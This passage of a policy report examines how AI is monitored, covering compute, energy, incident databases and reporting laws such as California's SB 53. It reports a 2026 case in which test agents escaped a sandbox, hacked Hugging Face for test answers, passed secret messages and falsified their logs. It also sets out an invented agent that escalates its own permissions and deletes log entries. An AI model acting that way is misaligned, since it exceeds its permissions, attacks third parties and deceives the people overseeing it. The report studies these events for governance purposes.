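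A data centre's computing capacity depends on its chips as well as its power. Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compares Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. It estimates that Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less computing per unit of energy. Comparing power alone would therefore understate the gap. Comparing two sites also doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, since Chinese companies can rent computing abroad or use smuggled chips.

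Smuggled chips are much harder to count. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate relies on public evidence, such as news investigations of smuggling networks, which covers only the deals that somebody discovered. The median is misleading without the range, which is wide enough to include both a minor leak and a serious failure of export controls.

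Checking where chips are, which the taxonomy classifies as verification, could replace some of this guesswork with a count. But Reuel and colleagues warn that monitoring built into hardware could allow unreasonable surveillance of legitimate users.

### Energy, water and minerals

Energy figures for AI can refer to a single query, a training run, a data centre or the whole sector, and some rely more on measurement than others.

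| What it covers | Electricity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A median text prompt to Google's Gemini, 2025 | 0.24 watt-hours | Measured by Google |
| The chips that trained the largest Llama 3.1 model | About 22 gigawatt-hours | Calculated from chip-hours and rated power |
| A data centre drawing a steady gigawatt for a year | 8.8 terawatt-hours | Calculated from power |
| All data centres, 2025 | About 485 terawatt-hours | Modelled by the International Energy Agency |
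| All data centres, 2030 | About 1,000 terawatt-hours | Projected by the International Energy Agency |

The figure for a query comes from *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Google's researchers measured their own servers and included idle machines and cooling. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours, so two valid figures for the same query can differ by more than half. The result applies to one company's typical text prompt and doesn't cover training, video generation or an agent that works for hours.

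A per-query figure is therefore a poor basis for estimating a sector total. A billion such prompts a day would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, a tiny fraction of the 485 terawatt-hours that *Enlit World* reported from the International Energy Agency (IEA) in April 2026. Most of the difference comes from uses that the per-query figure leaves out, including many data centre services unrelated to AI.

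The IEA has to model data centres' global electricity use because nobody collects meter readings from all of them. Its projection for 2030, which *Asianet Newsable* reported in November 2026, is based on governments' stated policies and implies growth of about 16% a year. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. Adding up companies' announced projects would be less reliable because plans in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can support. The IEA also expects developers won't build all of them.

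None of these totals measures the pollution from generating the electricity, which depends on whether a data centre runs on gas or hydropower, for example. Google estimated that its median prompt emits 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, but in that figure it credited itself for the clean energy it buys, which isn't necessarily the energy its servers use at a given hour.

Google's estimate of water use, 0.26 millilitres per prompt, covers cooling at its data centres but not the water that power plants use to generate the electricity. The total depends on the local climate, the cooling system and the source of power, so one company's average can't be used as an estimate for another.

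Figures for minerals are even scarcer. To estimate AI's share of rare-earth refining, a researcher would need to know how much of each material goes into a chip or server, where it was refined and how long the equipment lasts. The supply chain map by Cen and colleagues could help identify some of the suppliers, but it records deals rather than quantities of material.

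## Incident reports and company disclosures

If a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose, monitors learn of it only if somebody reports it, such as a user, a journalist or the company that runs the system. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not an event like this. How people use a product and what a developer's unreleased models do are even harder to observe from outside. Reports can describe harm more directly than download counts or compute estimates do, but they depend on people who may not notice a problem or may prefer not to disclose it.

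### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database, developed by the non-profit Partnership on AI, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both collect news articles about harm involving AI. The OECD finds these articles by scanning reputable media. The AI Incident Database also accepts reports from the public, and encourages them by ranking contributors on a leaderboard. Its editors use a guide that defines what counts as an incident.

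Reuel and colleagues point out that these databases probably contain only a fraction of all incidents because they rely on public sources. If a company quietly fixes a fault, there may be no article to collect. The databases are also likely to miss the small, pervasive harms that concerned the Ada Lovelace Institute. For example, a hiring tool might slightly lower the scores of older applicants, and no single applicant would have reason to suspect it.

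Companies' own monitoring has gaps too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

News articles also tend to leave out the technical details that would explain an incident. A story about dangerous advice from a chatbot may omit the model's version or the safeguards that were running. Without that information, a researcher can't tell whether a safety filter failed or the operator had switched it off.

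These databases are more useful as collections of cases than as measures of a trend, because their totals are hard to interpret. If 500 hospitals use the same faulty model, it is unclear whether that counts as one incident or 500, and Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes for classifying its entries by cause or type of harm, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so a count by type covers only some of the entries. A rising total could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it, or that journalists have become more interested in it.

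### What counts as an incident

Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions that databases and laws use. Four of them show how far apart these can be.

- **AI Incident Database.** Someone alleges that an AI system played a part in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment.
- **OECD.** The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. This includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD has a separate term, "hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to such harm.
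- **EU AI Act.** A "serious incident" must lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.
- **California's SB 53.** A "critical safety incident" can take four forms. Three involve actual harm: tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that does the same, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

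In one invented case, a chatbot tells a user to clean a bathroom with a mixture of bleach and acid, which would give off chlorine gas. The user knows better and ignores the advice. In a second invented case, an AI agent doing routine maintenance on its developer's servers gives itself extra permissions and deletes the log entries that would have alerted the monitoring software. An engineer notices before any harm occurs.

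| Definition | Dangerous advice that nobody follows | Agent that deceives its developer's monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, as near harm | Unclear, because it is hard to say who came close to harm |
| OECD | Not an incident, but possibly a hazard | Not an incident, but possibly a hazard |
| EU AI Act | No | No |
| SB 53 | No | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

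If the user follows the advice and dies, the event would meet both the OECD and EU definitions. It would probably still not meet the one in California's SB 53, because one death from bad advice is neither a loss of control nor a catastrophe. SB 53 can, however, cover a harmless deception, which the EU definition does not. Because the two regimes cover different events, a combined total of their reports would have no clear meaning.

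How near misses are handled matters most for prevention. Other high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology want companies to report every incident and near miss, whatever its severity. This would help reveal problems that look trivial individually but serious in aggregate. It could also give a small agency more reports than it can handle, especially if staff had to read each one.

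### Reporting duties in December 2026

Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents.

SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to notify California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version of the act would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Illinois also uses California's definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

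California's reporting duty already applies. In Europe, Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted amendments that Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers mainly a delay. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*), and few companies are likely to file Article 73 reports before then. The European Commission has a separate reporting template for general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models.

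California has not yet published totals for reports filed under SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't tell how many reports, if any, developers have filed. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

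### The Hugging Face breach

An event in July 2026 tested SB 53 and was quite similar to the invented case of the deceptive agent. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

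Arnold and Llerena compared these facts with SB 53. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception clause could apply. It was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to solve the task, because the public information at the time didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest element to satisfy was materially increased catastrophic risk, since the attack fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

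On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

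The falsified logs make the case for deception much stronger. The state had announced its view before the public knew about them, which illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law. A developer has to report an event only if it meets several disputed conditions, but nobody can judge whether it meets them without the information that a report should provide.

The investigation depended on OpenAI's permission. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did in that period, but don't show whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents earlier. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general has since sued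 OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards led to the hack. If the case proceeds, the state may be able to obtain records that the reporting law never required.

OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Under the proposal, developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face breach but not the invented maintenance agent, which deceived only its own developer.

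Arnold and Llerena would base the reporting duty on how much the government or the public could learn from an event. Reportable events would include unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. This standard would cover both cases, but it is vaguer, so they would let an agency refine the rules over time. The state published its own recommendations in November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include broader incident reporting and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency.

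### From incidents to threat models

Better reports could also help fill the shortage of detailed threat models that Reuel and colleagues identified. A threat model for the Hugging Face breach might have three stages: an agent escapes its sandbox, it attacks another organisation, and the attack succeeds before anyone stops it. The chance of harm in any one test would then be

P(harm) = P(escape) × P(attack, given escape) × P(success, given attack)

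To use invented numbers, suppose that in 10,000 such tests an agent escaped 200 times, attacked someone after 20 of those escapes, and succeeded in two of the attacks. The probabilities of escape, of attack after escape, and of an attack succeeding would be 2%, 10% and 10%, and the overall chance of harm would be one in 5,000. A database that recorded only completed harm would contain two entries, without showing that sandboxes had failed 200 times or that most escaped agents had done nothing further. If the next generation of models attacked after half of all escapes, harm would become five times as likely. Records of near misses could reveal the change before many more attacks succeeded.

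Investigators also need to know why each stage happened. For incidents involving AI agents, Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework that separates the system (such as its training), its circumstances (such as the tools it could use) and its errors (such as misreading a request). Applying it requires logs of the agent's actions and instructions. Sidhu and colleagues also cite work that uses language models to infer possible causes from incident reports, though the quality of these inferences is limited by the quality of the reports.

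SB 53 requires very little of this. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer could comply without explaining how secure the sandbox was, what the agents' instructions were, or how long the company took to notice. Under the European Commission's template, companies report what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definitive cause in a later report. That seems sensible if somebody follows up, because a company rarely understands a failure within days.

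Incident records are of limited help with threats that have not yet materialised, such as an AI-assisted pandemic. Threat models for these risks have to rely on experiments, expert judgement and comparisons with other technologies.

### Usage data

The invented example also needed the total number of tests. A count of incidents is hard to interpret without such a total. If one chatbot causes 30 incidents in three billion conversations and another causes five in ten million, the second has fewer incidents but a rate 50 times as high.

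Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to link incidents to usage data. They suggest asking companies how much people use their systems, in which sectors and regions, for what purposes, and how often the systems operate other software. From these data, a regulator might find that many employers screen job applications with the same few models, so a bias in one of them would affect applicants across the economy.

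No company has all of this information. When someone practises a language with Duolingo Max, which runs on an OpenAI model, Duolingo sees how they use the app. OpenAI processes the text too, but Duolingo and its users may expect OpenAI to treat it as private. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there may be no company that sees how they use it.

Companies and researchers can protect privacy by removing names and publishing only totals, or by studying conversations that users have agreed to share, as in the WildChat dataset. But Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers who recovered sensitive information from supposedly protected data. People who donate their conversations may also differ from those who don't, particularly if the latter are discussing their health or doing something illegal. A company's totals don't depend on who donates, but they cover only its own customers.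 Totals from a chatbot popular with programmers, for example, would overstate coding's share of all AI use.

Voluntary disclosure adds a further bias, because the most cooperative companies supply the most data. Governments have overcome this in other sectors. In Britain, payment companies regularly give the Office for National Statistics aggregated figures, and a 2017 law lets the office require businesses to answer its surveys. Similar powers over AI companies would work best if officials knew exactly which figures they needed. Requesting everything would be expensive for companies and could give officials more data than they could analyse.

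### Models inside the company

Usage figures for public products do not cover internal deployment, which often involves a developer's most capable models, sometimes run with fewer safeguards, as in OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. Monitoring only public products would then give an increasingly outdated picture of AI capabilities.

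SB 53 gives the state limited information about internal deployment. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have an incentive to assess less when a duty to report depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment.

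An outside organisation with access to a company's internal records can learn much more. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how quickly the company's models were improving. It found that they were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

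Epoch's public data suggest that progress had already sped up around April 2024, so METR may have found a second acceleration on top of the first. However, the two organisations measured different things, and METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks at one company. A model may get better at making a program run faster, where success is easy to check, without improving as much at choosing research questions.

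Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The finding still deserves considerable weight, because METR saw the evidence and Anthropic didn't write the conclusion. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which is a good reason not to rely on companies' descriptions of themselves, even when the companies are fairly open. Kaplan's statement about training compute calls for similar caution.

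### Secrecy and disclosure

Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. Publishing a method that makes AI research twice as fast could speed up the race that monitors are worried about. Criminals can also use incident reports to find out which attacks work, and competitors can learn from usage data where to find customers. Confidentiality may even produce better information, because a company that investigates its own failures and publishes the results currently attracts more criticism than one that doesn't investigate. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest that the law could let companies submit anonymised and combined reports.

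But secrecy can also protect companies from justified criticism. Stein and colleagues note that in other industries, keeping post-release monitoring of products fully confidential has sometimes led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. Publicity also brings in expertise that a state agency may lack. After the Hugging Face breach, academics and employees of rival companies quickly asked useful questions about the sandbox and the agents' instructions. If OpenAI had reported the breach only to the Office of Emergency Services, few of those people would have known about it.

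Sharing incident reports within government is a partial solution. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security. Some states restrict sharing more tightly. Arnold and Llerena criticise rules that would leave assessments of internal use with an Illinois state agency, because the federal government may be the only body able to act on them.

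The case for secrecy is much stronger for details of an unpatched software flaw or a faster training method, which could do real damage, than for the number of incidents a company has reported or a description of what an investigator was forbidden to examine. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, treats the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Publishing incident counts and the limits placed on investigators would serve that purpose with little risk of harm. Keeping companies anonymous will be difficult, though, because there are so few large frontier developers that even a vague account of an unusual incident in California's first annual report may identify the company.
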